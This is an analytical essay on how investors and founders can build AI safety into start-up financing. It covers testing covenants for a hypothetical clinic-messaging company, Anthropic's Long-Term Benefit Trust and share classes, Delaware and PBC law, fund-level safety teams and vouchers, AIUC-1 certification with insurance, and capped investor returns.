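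Impact funds, which seek social as well as financial results, have been drafting terms like these for longer. In *Contracts with Benefits*, Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2021) studied such funds' confidential contracts and found that most kept the usual financial pay terms for managers. The funds pursued their social aims mainly through duties about how they operated and who oversaw them. A safety-minded fund could do the same without inventing a new pay formula.

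An investor using a SAFE can negotiate less, because the standard form leaves little open except the valuation cap. Any safety promise has to go in a separate signed letter. Someone buying 1% of a popular company will probably get such a letter only if a larger investor wants it too.

### A testing covenant that can be enforced

For the clinic company, a covenant in plain words might read as follows.

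> Before the program drafts a reply to any real patient, a tester approved by both sides will run it on 300 messages that two doctors have marked as emergencies. At least 100 will be in Spanish. The company will not see the messages first. If the program treats more than two as routine, the company will not release it. The company may ask for another test, on new messages, after telling the tester in writing what it has changed. It will also repeat the test before using a new version of the model. The tester will send every result to the company and the investor on the same day. At closing, the investor will set aside $60,000 for the tests. It will pay the company's second instalment within five days of receiving the first result, whether the program passed or failed. If the company uses the program without a pass, it will switch the program off within 24 hours and tell every clinic affected.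 The investor may withhold later payments until the program passes.

The number of test messages the covenant requires and the number of mistakes it allows matter a great deal. Suppose the program treats one emergency in 50 as routine. If the test messages resemble real ones and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 6% chance of passing the 300-message test. If the covenant required only 30 messages and allowed no mistakes, the same program would pass 55% of the time. A much better program that misses one emergency in 500 would pass the 300-message test about 98% of the time, so the covenant would rarely delay a good product.

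Repeated attempts would weaken the test. A program with a 6% chance of passing has a 46% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so the company must change something before it tries again. Finding 300 emergency messages may also be difficult. Doctors would probably have to write some, and invented messages may be easier to recognise than the ones frightened people send.

Founders might prefer a shorter promise, such as "The company will use reasonable efforts to test its AI responsibly, in line with industry best practice." Suppose they then test the program on 30 English messages the night before launch, see no mistakes and release it. If the investor complained, the founders could reply that they made an effort, that other start-ups do less and that nobody mentioned Spanish. To win in court, the investor would have to show what best practice is for a kind of product that has existed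 for only a few years. By then the program might have handled thousands of real messages.

The precise version of the covenant covers only the harms it mentions, so it does nothing about leaked records. The company can't keep its promise to retest if the model's developer changes the model without warning, so the covenant depends on the supplier contract too. The two sides can also agree to drop the covenant, and with forty clinics waiting and a funding round due in March, the investor may want to launch as badly as the founders do. The parties could prevent this by agreeing that the covenant can't be dropped without the consent of someone who owns no shares.

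### When the investor threatens to stop paying

That person would be a limited version of what Weiss calls an alignment steward. A steward could give advice, block particular decisions or control the whole company. Weiss suggests that professional stewards might one day each serve many start-ups, which would make them cheaper. The clinic company might need one for only a few days a year, to decide whether to allow an exception to the testing covenant.

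The earlier example of a steward under financial pressure has a third case, and the three cases together show when the pressure does harm. As before, a safety feature adds 10 to the product's value to society. Unless the company releases the product at once, the investor will let the company fail, leaving it worth 0.

| Value without the feature | Value with it | Steward's choice without the threat | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
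|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing: 0 | Release nothing: 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release: 5 | Let the company fail: 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release: 15 | Release without the feature: 5 | 10 |

At −15 the product is harmful even with the feature, so the steward never releases it and the threat changes nothing. At −5 the feature would make the product worth having, but there is no money to build it. At 5 the steward gives in, because a flawed but useful product is better than none. The steward makes the best available choice in every case. The threat harms society most when the product is already good, because refusing would then mean losing a useful product.

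Weiss argues that a steward could resist this pressure completely only by putting risk reduction above everything else, and that such a steward would also keep useful products from the public. Weiss may underrate the value of a reputation for refusing. An investor who knows the steward won't give in must either pay for the feature or lose its whole stake, and it might well pay. But the steward could misjudge the investor, especially if it is a fund that expects most of its companies to fail anyway.

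Money is a more reliable defence. If the feature takes three months to build, a steward with access to three months of wages can ignore the threat in both of the lower rows. A foundation could promise that sum as an emergency loan. The investment contract could also list the only grounds on which the investor may withhold its next payment, and leave out delays for safety work. Both the loan promise and the contract term have to be in place before the cash runs out.

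Investors aren't the only people who can apply this pressure. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Weiss recounts how Microsoft offered Altman a job, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. The board reinstated Altman after five days, and three of the four directors who had wanted the dismissal lost their seats. It's hard to know whether the dismissal would have made OpenAI safer, but the directors' legal power to dismiss Altman wasn't enough to keep him out.

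### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created the most prominent steward that still exists in roughly its original form. In 2023 it gave a special class of shares, Class T, to an independent trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who could elect and remove more directors as time passed and the company raised more money. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as an addition to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

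Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as part of its application to sell shares to the public, sets out the current terms, under which the company would have five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
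| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has real but indirect power over the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its filing, denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who objected to the release of a new model couldn't order the company to stop. They could advise against it or replace the directors they had chosen, and the new directors could then instruct the managers. Replacing directors takes time, so the arrangement is better suited to changing a company's direction than to stopping one release.

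The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three trust directors and three others, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

The trustees' expertise is mostly in policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and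 risk committee consists of two directors: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. These trustees and directors should be able to judge what a model could do to hospitals or banks, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a test of the model was any good.

Other people can also overrule the trust. In the original design, large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together do the same. The agreement governing the trust isn't public, as loops notes, so outsiders can't easily judge how secure the trustees are. Anyone copying the design should publish that agreement, because stewards are much less independent if the founders can remove them.

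The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave. Amazon and Google's Class N shares carry almost no votes, but removing votes doesn't reduce the influence that comes from supplying money and computing power, which Weiss argues is much of the influence large technology companies have over AI start-ups.

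Anthropic could ask investors to accept this structure because they were very eager to invest. Its early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the usual size. A twelve-person company asking for the same structure would probably have to accept a lower price for its shares, and it might not find any investors.

### What ordinary corporate law already allows

A small company may not need a special structure. Weiss argues that the ordinary Delaware corporation, the usual legal form for US start-ups, already allows most of what such structures are meant to achieve. Its directors must serve shareholders' interests, but they may pay for safety if they believe accidents and lawsuits would cost shareholders more in the long run. Courts rarely overrule directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over particular decisions, and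 Delaware courts have upheld such promises when they were narrow and reasonable.

The law also lets investors limit the directors' power to weaken safety commitments. A start-up's charter can give a shareholder a veto over stated decisions. Section 122(18), a recent addition to Delaware's corporate law, lets a company sign a contract that requires a named person's consent before it acts. The clinic company could use such a contract to give a steward the final say on exceptions to the testing covenant. Weiss cautions that courts have not yet settled the section's limits, and that other shareholders might still challenge the contract as a breach of the directors' duties.

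The case for a PBC is strongest when safety costs shareholders money. In the earlier example, the clinic company spent $150,000 on testing and got back $110,000, while patients gained $320,000. Directors of an ordinary corporation could probably defend the $40,000 loss by pointing to the company's reputation. Their defense would be weaker if they had written in the minutes that they accepted the loss for the patients' sake. An investor's promise not to sue wouldn't help them, because it can't cover an intentional breach of duty. Directors of a PBC have to balance patients' interests against shareholders', so they can record their real reason.

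The difference is larger when the company is being sold. Directors of an ordinary corporation selling itself for cash generally have to seek the best price and may not accept less to benefit others. The PBC statute requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with other people's interests, which gives them a better argument for accepting a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

But a PBC's directors don't have to put safety first. Shareholders with a large enough stake may sue if the directors ignore the public benefit, though Weiss knows of no reported case in Delaware. Patients can't sue on this ground. The form is still unusual among start-ups. Weiss cites research that found 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture fund investments overall. Becoming a PBC would protect the clinic company's directors if they wanted to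 pay for the tester, but the deal would still need the testing covenant in case they didn't.

A trust has an advantage over both because it can outlast the investors. Many of an investor's contractual rights end when it sells its shares or the company lists on a stock exchange. A trust with its own class of shares can keep its powers after a listing, as Anthropic's is designed to do. If the clinic company had only the testing covenant, it would need to repeat the promise to someone who intended to stay, such as the clinics.

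## Supplying safety expertise after the investment

The testing covenant requires the clinic company to pass a demanding test, and perhaps nobody on its staff of twelve has ever run one. An investor can lend the company a specialist, mentor the founders, pay an outside tester, or send the company to a firm that certifies and insures AI products. The times in the first three rows below come from illustrative budgets.

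| Kind of help | Who pays | Who sees the results | Time per company | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist shared among a fund's companies | General partner or limited partners | The company and usually the fund | About eight weeks a year | Several companies need help at once, or founders hide problems |
| Mentoring | The fund, in a partner's time | Founder and mentor, often with nothing in writing | About an hour a week | The fault is one the founder doesn't know about |
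| Voucher for an outside tester | A fund, foundation or government | The company and anyone the voucher's terms name | About 18 working days | The company picks an easy tester, or nobody fixes the faults |
| Standard tied to insurance | Usually the company | Certifier, auditor and customers who ask | Four to eight weeks, then quarterly tests | The harm falls outside the certificate or the policy |

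### A team shared among twenty companies

Suppose a $100 million fund with 20 companies charges a 2% annual fee, which gives it $2 million a year. Three safety specialists at $300,000 each would cost $900,000 a year, which is 45% of the fee, or $45,000 per company. Ignoring holidays, the three would work a total of 156 weeks a year, so each company would get about eight weeks of one specialist's time. Hiring a specialist for every company would cost $6 million a year, three times the fee.

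In eight weeks at the clinic company, the specialist could spend two weeks watching nurses use the program and listing what might go wrong, three preparing test messages with doctors, and one running the test. That leaves two weeks for helping the engineers fix faults and for testing again when the rented model changes. The specialist could then reuse the method at the next company that handles medical text.

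But companies won't need help at evenly spaced times. Suppose each company launches once a year on a random date and wants its eight weeks of help just before the launch. In about 43% of two-month periods, more than three companies will want a specialist, and at least one will have to wait or launch without one. A general partner will be tempted to send the specialists to the companies most likely to earn large returns. The fund's agreement could instead give priority to the companies whose failures would hurt people most.

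The team should also grow with the fund. In a first year with five companies, three specialists could give each company 31 weeks of combined work, which is more than most could use, so the fund might start with one specialist.

Few general partners would give up 45% of their fee to fund the shared team. Limited partners could fund it through an extra charge of 0.9% a year, but the charge wouldn't pay for itself. Safety work at the clinic company added $22,000 to the value of the investor's stake over two years. If the team added as much value at all 20 companies, the fund's stakes would gain $440,000 over two years, while the team would cost $1.8 million. Only limited partners with a public mission are likely to agree to the charge.

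### Mentoring and the funds that offer help today

Mentoring is much cheaper. At the Safe AI Fund, Ralston promises weekly office hours to help founders set priorities, work out what customers want and raise more money. McKay reported that the fund also offers introductions to investors and coaching on applications to Y Combinator, which Ralston used to run. This support could help a new founder, but it doesn't involve testing the product.

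If weekly sessions last an hour, the founder gets about 50 hours a year, or a little over one working week. A mentor with safety expertise could use that time to ask, for example, how the program handles messages in Spanish, and to ask again each week until somebody has checked. But the mentor hears only what the founder brings up, so a founder who has decided to launch without testing can talk about hiring instead.

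The Safe AI Fund backs companies that make safety and security products. If its mentoring helps them sell more, other companies may do more testing, which is roughly how Ralston expects profit to improve safety. But Ralston's announcement and McKay's report describe what the fund offered at its launch, not what founders have received. Ralston declined to disclose the size of the fund or how many companies it would back, so it is hard to judge how much time he could give each one.

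Other funds also concentrate on makers of safety tools. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists Juniper Ventures, a venture firm that invests in AI safety start-ups. Former founders run it, and Ralston is one of its backers. The directory also lists Seldon Lab, which runs a 12-week programme in San Francisco for very young companies working on safety and assurance technology. The Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund from the venture firm Menlo Ventures and Anthropic, invests more broadly in early-stage AI start-ups, including some that make "trust and safety tooling". The clinic company could therefore seek money from it, but the directory's entry mentions no help with testing. These short entries are no evidence that the firms have improved safety at the companies they back.

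The British government's UK Sovereign AI Fund is much larger. According to its homepage, it has £500 million and makes early-stage investments of up to £10 million on market terms. It also offers each start-up as much as 1 million hours of computing on the country's largest AI supercomputers, faster visas, access to national datasets, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. The homepage doesn't list safety testing as part of this support. It lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of five sectors the fund wants to invest in, and presents the government's AI Security Institute as a reason to build in Britain, not as a service for the fund's companies.

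| Fund | Companies it backs | Support it offers | Safety testing in the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Fund | Makers of safety and security products | $100,000, office hours, introductions | None announced |
| Juniper Ventures | AI safety start-ups | Investment | None listed in the directory |
| Anthology Fund | AI start-ups generally, including makers of safety tools | Investment | None listed in the directory |
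| UK Sovereign AI Fund | British AI start-ups, with assurance as one of five priority sectors | Investment, computing, visas, data, contracts | None listed on its homepage |

Free computing could still help with safety at a company that trains its own models, because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing. The clinic company rents its model and needs to run only 300 messages, which costs almost nothing. It needs more of doctors' time and someone who knows how to design the test. A fast visa might help it hire that person from abroad, if it could afford the salary.

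### Vouchers for outside testers

The UK fund's computing hours work much like a voucher, since the start-up receives a service that someone else has paid for. For the price of the three specialists, a fund could give each of its 20 companies a $45,000 voucher to spend with an outside tester. At an invented rate of $2,500 a day, the voucher would buy 18 days, less than half the time a company would get from the shared team. But the clinic company could hire someone who knows medical software and another company could hire a security expert, while a team of three is unlikely to be good at both.

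Not every company will need a test every year. If only half of them use their vouchers, the same budget allows $90,000 each, which covers the $60,000 of tests in the covenant and leaves $30,000 for repairs. If all of them do, each gets $45,000, and the clinic company would have to find another $15,000. That might be useful, since a company that pays part of the bill is more likely to read the report.

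If companies choose their own testers, testers who want more work will learn to be less strict. The fund could approve a list of testers, assign one at random, and pay the full fee whatever the result. The voucher's terms should also specify who receives the report, because otherwise the company can withhold an unfavorable one.

Founders who suspect that a test's results would delay their launch have the most reason to leave the voucher unused, so the fund needs to combine it with a covenant that requires the test. Someone also has to fix the faults the test finds. At a company of twelve, a report listing thirty problems could go unread unless one employee has time set aside for it.

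### Standards tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells assurance to ordinary AI companies, most of which don't make safety tools. It began in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by Nat Friedman's firm NFDG (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 it raised another $40 million, bringing the total to $55 million, according to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026). These investments funded AIUC itself, so AI companies still have to buy its assurance or find an investor who will buy it for them.

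According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC's business had three parts at its launch. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. It arranges audits against that standard, and it offers liability insurance to companies that sell agents and to their customers. AIUC says the policies cover losses of up to $50 million (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*).

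AIUC-1 certification takes most organisations about four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, an auditing firm that earns money from the process. The company first decides which agents to include. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in its policies, records and technical protections, and help it fill them. Next they attack the system to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, obeys instructions hidden in text or takes unsafe actions. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. For a start-up, the second step may be more useful than the certificate, because people who have seen other companies' mistakes help it correct its own. Sigman advises companies to have clear documents and a named owner for each system ready before they start, but a very young company may have neither.

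AIUC has produced more publicly visible results than the funds have. Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable became the first coding agent platform with the certificate. Lovable's customers have cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. In November the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had the certificate too, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC has also issued a policy to the voice AI company ElevenLabs for data leaks and for financial losses caused by invented facts, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). All three customers are far bigger than the clinic company, and a certificate doesn't show that accidents became rarer. Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*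 that founders had mixed reactions to the idea at its launch.

The case for insurance is that an insurer has money at stake and so has to estimate the risk. In the clinic example, testing cut the expected losses of the company and the clinics by $104,000 over two years. An insurer that covered all those losses would expect to pay that much less in claims, so it could charge a company that tested a lower premium. The commentator Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m* that this pressure will discipline companies faster than any government framework.

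Insurance could do even more if patients could claim, because an insurer can pay for losses that would bankrupt the company. If the policy covered those claims and patients reliably won them, the insurer's expected saving from testing would rise to $424,000, and it would willingly pay the $150,000 testing bill itself. But patients may never learn that the program misread their message, and the insurer has no financial reason to prevent a harm that nobody claims for.

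Very large losses are also a problem. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that AI policies cover $9 million to $50 million each, while the risks run into the billions, and that insurers are pulling back. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that ordinary business policies increasingly exclude AI, and that Harbor, a rival to AIUC, had raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. That could prevent more harm than a yearly certificate, provided the software can recognise bad decisions.

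### Who checks the certifier

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The company also chooses what the certificate covers, because the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The clinic company could certify the version that drafts replies in English and leave out the one that answers at night. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous.

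AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified careless companies. The strength of that argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 from a certificate, and approving a careless company adds two percentage points to the chance of a $5 million claim. The expected cost is $100,000, so a certifier that bears the whole loss should refuse. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss, the certifier's expected cost is only $10,000, less than it earns from the certificate. Established insurers back AIUC's policies, according to Coverager and TBPN Digest. Those insurers have good reason to check AIUC's work and may be a better safeguard than its own incentive.

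Zeltser and Stan also describe the testing differently. Stan writes that all 51 requirements need outside attack tests each quarter. Zeltser writes that AIUC runs the quarterly tests itself, and that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society. AIUC is independent of the company it tests, but not of the certificate. A customer should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results and the exact product and model version they cover.

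The standards organisation BSI now audits companies' policies and controls for the certificate, as Schellman does. In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used security report on software suppliers. Its involvement would answer much of Zeltser's criticism if the AICPA, rather than AIUC, decided who was fit to audit.

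### When the investor owns the company being tested

An investor that pays for assurance has a similar conflict. Suppose the fund owns 20% of the clinic company, which is about to raise money at a valuation of $20 million, so the fund's stake is worth $4 million. If a bad test report cuts the valuation to $15 million, the fund loses $1 million on paper, more than the yearly cost of its whole safety team. The fund can influence the result without falsifying anything, by scheduling the test for after the funding round, asking for easier test messages, or describing a serious fault as something to fix in the next version.

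A fund wants an accurate report when it is deciding whether to invest more. Its specialists can therefore be quite trustworthy as private advisers, but much less so when clinics or new investors rely on their conclusions. The fund should call its specialists' work advice and leave assurance to someone else. Specialists who helped build the test and fix the faults would also be judging their own work if they provided the assurance.

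Founders will tell the specialist less if everything they say reaches the partner who decides on their next payment. The fund could promise to keep ordinary problems between the specialist and the company, with an exception for serious danger to users. The fund and the company should agree on that exception in writing beforehand, with examples, since a founder and a specialist may disagree about what counts as serious. Specialists also need to keep each company's secrets from the others, especially its competitors.

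An outside assessor needs some protection from the fund that pays for the work. The assessor should send the finished report on the same day to the company's board, the fund and the outsider who rules on exceptions to the covenant. The partner responsible for the investment shouldn't see drafts, and the assessor's pay shouldn't depend on the fund's profits. A fund that owns part of a firm that tests products or writes standards, as Ralston's does, should disclose the stake before sending its companies to that firm.

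The assessor also needs a right to publish. The company could have 30 days to fix faults, and it could remove patients' details and instructions that would help an attacker from the report, but it shouldn't be able to remove the result. Even then, a fund that tests 20 companies could commission public reports only on the ones it expects to pass. Announcing each test before it starts would help, because clinics could then ask about any report that never appeared.

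Neither right is much use if the fund can dismiss the assessor after a bad result. A fixed two-year contract, with the money deposited at the start, would prevent that. The fund could end it early only for listed reasons, such as missed deadlines or a breach of confidentiality, and only with the agreement of someone who owns no shares in the company. An assessor who hopes for a second contract may still be gentle towards the end of the first, so it would be safer for a foundation or a group of customers to choose the next assessor.

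A fund with $900,000 a year could pay for both kinds of help. Two specialists would cost $600,000 and give each of the 20 companies about five weeks. The other $300,000 would buy five outside tests at $60,000 each. Testing all 20 companies at that rate would take four years, so the clinic company should be among the first, before its program answers a real patient.

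## Setting a cap on investor returns

A shared safety team is likely to cost a fund far more than it adds to the value of the fund's shares. A return cap would instead fund safety work from the very large gains on the few investments that succeed. It might also change what investors ask a company to do. Weiss finds both aims in OpenAI's announcements about its cap. A cap can achieve one aim without the other, so anyone designing a cap should decide early which matters more.

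### What the investor receives

Call the sum invested I, the investor's share of the company when it is sold s, the sale price V and the cap multiple k. Then:

- The investor receives the smaller of sV and kI.
- The surplus is whatever sV exceeds kI by, and zero if it doesn't.

An investor who pays $2 million for 10% of a company and accepts a 20-times cap can receive at most $40 million. The cap has no effect unless the company sells for more than $400 million, the price at which 10% is worth $40 million. If the company sells for $1 billion, the investor's 10% is worth $100 million, so the investor gets $40 million and the remaining $60 million is surplus.

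Later funding rounds raise the sale price above which the cap applies. If the company sells a fifth of itself in each of three rounds, a 10% stake shrinks to 5.12%, and the cap applies only if the company sells for more than $781 million. The surplus from a billion-dollar sale falls from $60 million to $11.2 million, which would leave a foundation that had budgeted for the first figure with a large shortfall.

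A cap set as a multiple of the investment also stays the same however long the investor waits. Twenty times the investment is a return of 82% a year over five years but 35% a year over ten. An investor who has almost reached the cap gains nothing by waiting, and may press for a quick sale when the company needs another year of testing. The contract could instead cap the yearly rate of return. At 25% a year, the investor who paid $2 million could receive up to $6.1 million after five years or $18.6 million after ten. This removes the reason to hurry, but each year of delay then reduces the surplus from any given sale price.

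### One investment or a whole fund

A cap set at a given multiple has very different effects depending on whether it applies to each investment or to the fund's total. For example, a fund might put $5 million into each of 20 companies. Ten return nothing, six return the money invested, three return five times that amount and one returns 60 times. Ignoring fees, the fund invests $100 million and receives $405 million, $300 million of it from one company. The yearly returns below assume that all the money is invested at the start and returned ten years later.

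| Cap | Fund receives | Surplus | Return a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $405 million | $0 | 15.0% |
| 10 times on each investment | $155 million | $250 million | 4.5% |
| 3 times on each investment | $90 million | $315 million | −1.0% |
| 3 times on the whole fund | $300 million | $105 million | 11.6% |

Even a generous-sounding 3-times cap can make a fund lose money if it applies to each investment, because the fund bears all its losses but keeps only a small part of the gain that was supposed to cover them. For example, a fund's best $5 million investment might return $15 million instead of $300 million, leaving the fund with an overall loss of $10 million. A cap on the whole fund applies only after the winners have made up for the failures, so the limited partners can still triple their money.

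This fund would lose money if the cap on each investment were below 3.5 times. The cap on each investment would have to be 39 times to allow the same $300 million as the fund-wide cap. A fund manager offered "a 10-times cap" should therefore first ask whether it applies to each investment or to the whole fund.

The per-investment caps appear to produce far more surplus, but most of it would never exist because hardly anyone would put money into a fund that expects to earn 4.5% a year, let alone one that expects to lose money. A venture fund can't accept a per-investment cap because it needs the gains from some companies to cover its losses on others. An investor with a large stake in one company and no other losses to cover might accept one.

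Under a cap on the whole fund, once the fund has received $300 million, neither the general partner nor the limited partners gain anything more from the companies they still own, so they may neglect them or sell them cheaply. Letting the investors keep a tenth of everything above the cap would give them some reason to manage those companies well, but would take $10.5 million out of the $105 million surplus. The fund agreement also has to say how the cap affects the general partner's pay. A 20% share of the uncapped $305 million profit is $61 million, while 20% of the capped $200 million is $40 million. Paying the larger sum encourages the general partner to keep looking for a hugely profitable company. Such a company produces the surplus, but a safety-minded limited partner may not want to reward that search.

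Limited partners who invest in many funds face the same problem when each fund's returns are capped. If three $100 million funds each return $90 million and a fourth returns $405 million, the four return $675 million on $400 million. A 3-times cap on each fund reduces that to $570 million. This loss is much smaller than the one from per-investment caps, because gains within each fund have already offset most of its failures, but it would still matter to a pension fund.

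### Limiting dividends

Britain has used a different kind of limit for two decades. A community interest company is a limited company that must operate for the benefit of a community, and an "asset lock" prevents it from handing its assets to private owners. Under the current rules, set out in *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, it may pay private shareholders no more than 35% of its profits as dividends and must keep the rest or spend it on the community. It can buy back its shares only for what the shareholders paid, and if it closes, they get back their investment and any unpaid dividend. It can become a charity but not an ordinary company.

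If the clinic company took this form and earned £10 million a year, its private shareholders could receive a total of £3.5 million. Someone who had paid £2 million for 10% of the shares would get £350,000 a year and take almost six years to recover the investment. The payments could then continue forever, so the rule doesn't limit the investor's total return. But it does prevent investors from earning a venture return in the usual way, by selling a company for many times what they paid after taking no dividends. The form therefore suits a business with steady profits and is a poor fit for a start-up that reinvests everything for eight years.

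Until 2014 a second limit, much closer to a return cap, restricted the dividend on each share to a percentage of what its holder had paid the company for it. The limit began at five percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate and rose to 20% in 2010. The CIC Regulator, the official who oversees community interest companies, decided to abolish it and gave the reasons in *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013). Few of these companies had ever declared a dividend, and almost all of those had calculated it wrongly. Fewer than a quarter had shares at all, compared with over 95% of ordinary companies, and raising the limit in 2010 had hardly changed that proportion. One fund manager wrote that its funds had never invested in a community interest company and were very unlikely to do so under the existing rules.

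A cap based on money invested gives almost nothing to founders and employees who contributed years of work instead. In an example from the same document, four founders each hold one £1 share, and the company has £1,000 available for dividends. With a per-share limit of 40%, each founder would receive 40p, and would need 625 shares to collect a quarter of the money. Founders and employees therefore need a different base for the cap, and the contract could use the salary they gave up. An engineer who accepted $60,000 a year less than the market rate for four years would count as having invested $240,000, so a 10-times cap would allow $2.4 million.

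There is some evidence that the per-share limit deterred investors, but it isn't strong. Of the 38 people and organisations that answered the regulator's questions, 22 thought the two limits together were too cumbersome and nine didn't. Many of the 22 were funding organisations, which would benefit from larger payouts. Many community interest companies also rely on grants, and the current guidance says funders tend to prefer companies without shares. Complexity probably deterred some investors, since almost nobody managed to do the calculation.

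The government's announcement, *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014), says the per-share limit had discouraged investors and stopped shareholders from sharing in a company's success. The 35% limit stayed. By March 2025 there were 37,081 community interest companies, according to the *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025), more than four times as many as in late 2013. That total includes companies with no shareholders to pay, so it doesn't show that removing the per-share limit attracted investors.

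### Buying the investor out

A company can also cap returns by buying back its shares. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Building The CI Corporation*, an early brief from a group that designs new ways to govern technology, proposes this for both investors and entrepreneurs. With each share issue, the company would write a call option requiring it to buy the shares back at an agreed price. The investor would get a fair return without a permanent claim on the profits. The brief rates the idea's readiness at 2 out of 9.

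The word "requiring" needs care, because a duty to buy the investor's shares could ruin the company. An ordinary call option gives the company a right to buy, which it would use only when the shares were worth more than the agreed price. If the clinic company were worth $100 million, the investor's 10% would be worth $10 million, but a duty to buy at the 20-times price would force the company to pay $40 million, guaranteeing the investor's profit instead of capping it.

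A company with the right to buy back an investor's shares still needs the cash to do so. A company worth $1 billion on paper might not have $40 million to spare, and borrowing it could use up the money for testing. The contract should therefore apply the same cap on returns if someone buys the whole company before it has bought back the shares.

A buy-back also doesn't by itself create a fund for safety work. When a billion-dollar company pays $40 million for a tenth of its shares, the other shareholders are left owning a company worth $960 million. Their shares were worth $900 million before, so they gain the $60 million surplus. If the founders own most of those shares, the cap mainly benefits them. To fund safety work, the contract has to give the surplus to a named recipient, for example by issuing that recipient shares worth $60 million at the time of the buy-back.

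The same brief describes windfall distributions, in which a company promises in advance to donate much of any extremely large profit above an agreed threshold. This limits every shareholder's gains without requiring a separate cap for each. The Collective Intelligence Project gives this approach the same readiness score of 2 and thinks it would need outside enforcement, because a company could otherwise reconsider its promise when the profits arrived.

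### What a capped investor wants

The case for using a cap to change behaviour assumes that investors will give up some profit to protect other people, but only up to a point. A cap limits the profit they could make, so they are more likely to put protecting others first. It can also help when investors don't care about anyone else, as the clinic company example shows.

In the earlier example, the delay for testing made the billion-dollar outcome 0.1 percentage points less likely. An investor with a fifth of the shares lost $200,000 from the delay and gained $22,000 from the testing. If that investor had paid $2 million and accepted a 10-times cap, it would receive at most $20 million from the billion-dollar outcome instead of $200 million. The delay would then cost it $20,000, slightly less than it gained from the testing. With a 20-times cap, the delay would cost it $40,000, and it would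 still want to skip the tests. A founder with 60% of the shares and no cap would lose $600,000 from the delay under either investor cap.

Weiss shows that a cap can also have the opposite effect. In one example, two shareholders, Romeo and Juliette, each own half of a start-up called Alpha, which they expect to sell for $100 million. Only Romeo's return is capped. The managers propose a safety feature that is good for society and has an even chance of raising the sale price to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, an average gain of $5 million. Either shareholder can veto the feature.

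Juliette's half gains $2.5 million on average, so she agrees. Romeo's answer depends on his cap.

| Romeo's cap | Payout without the feature | Average payout with it | Effect on Romeo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million | Gains $2.5 million |

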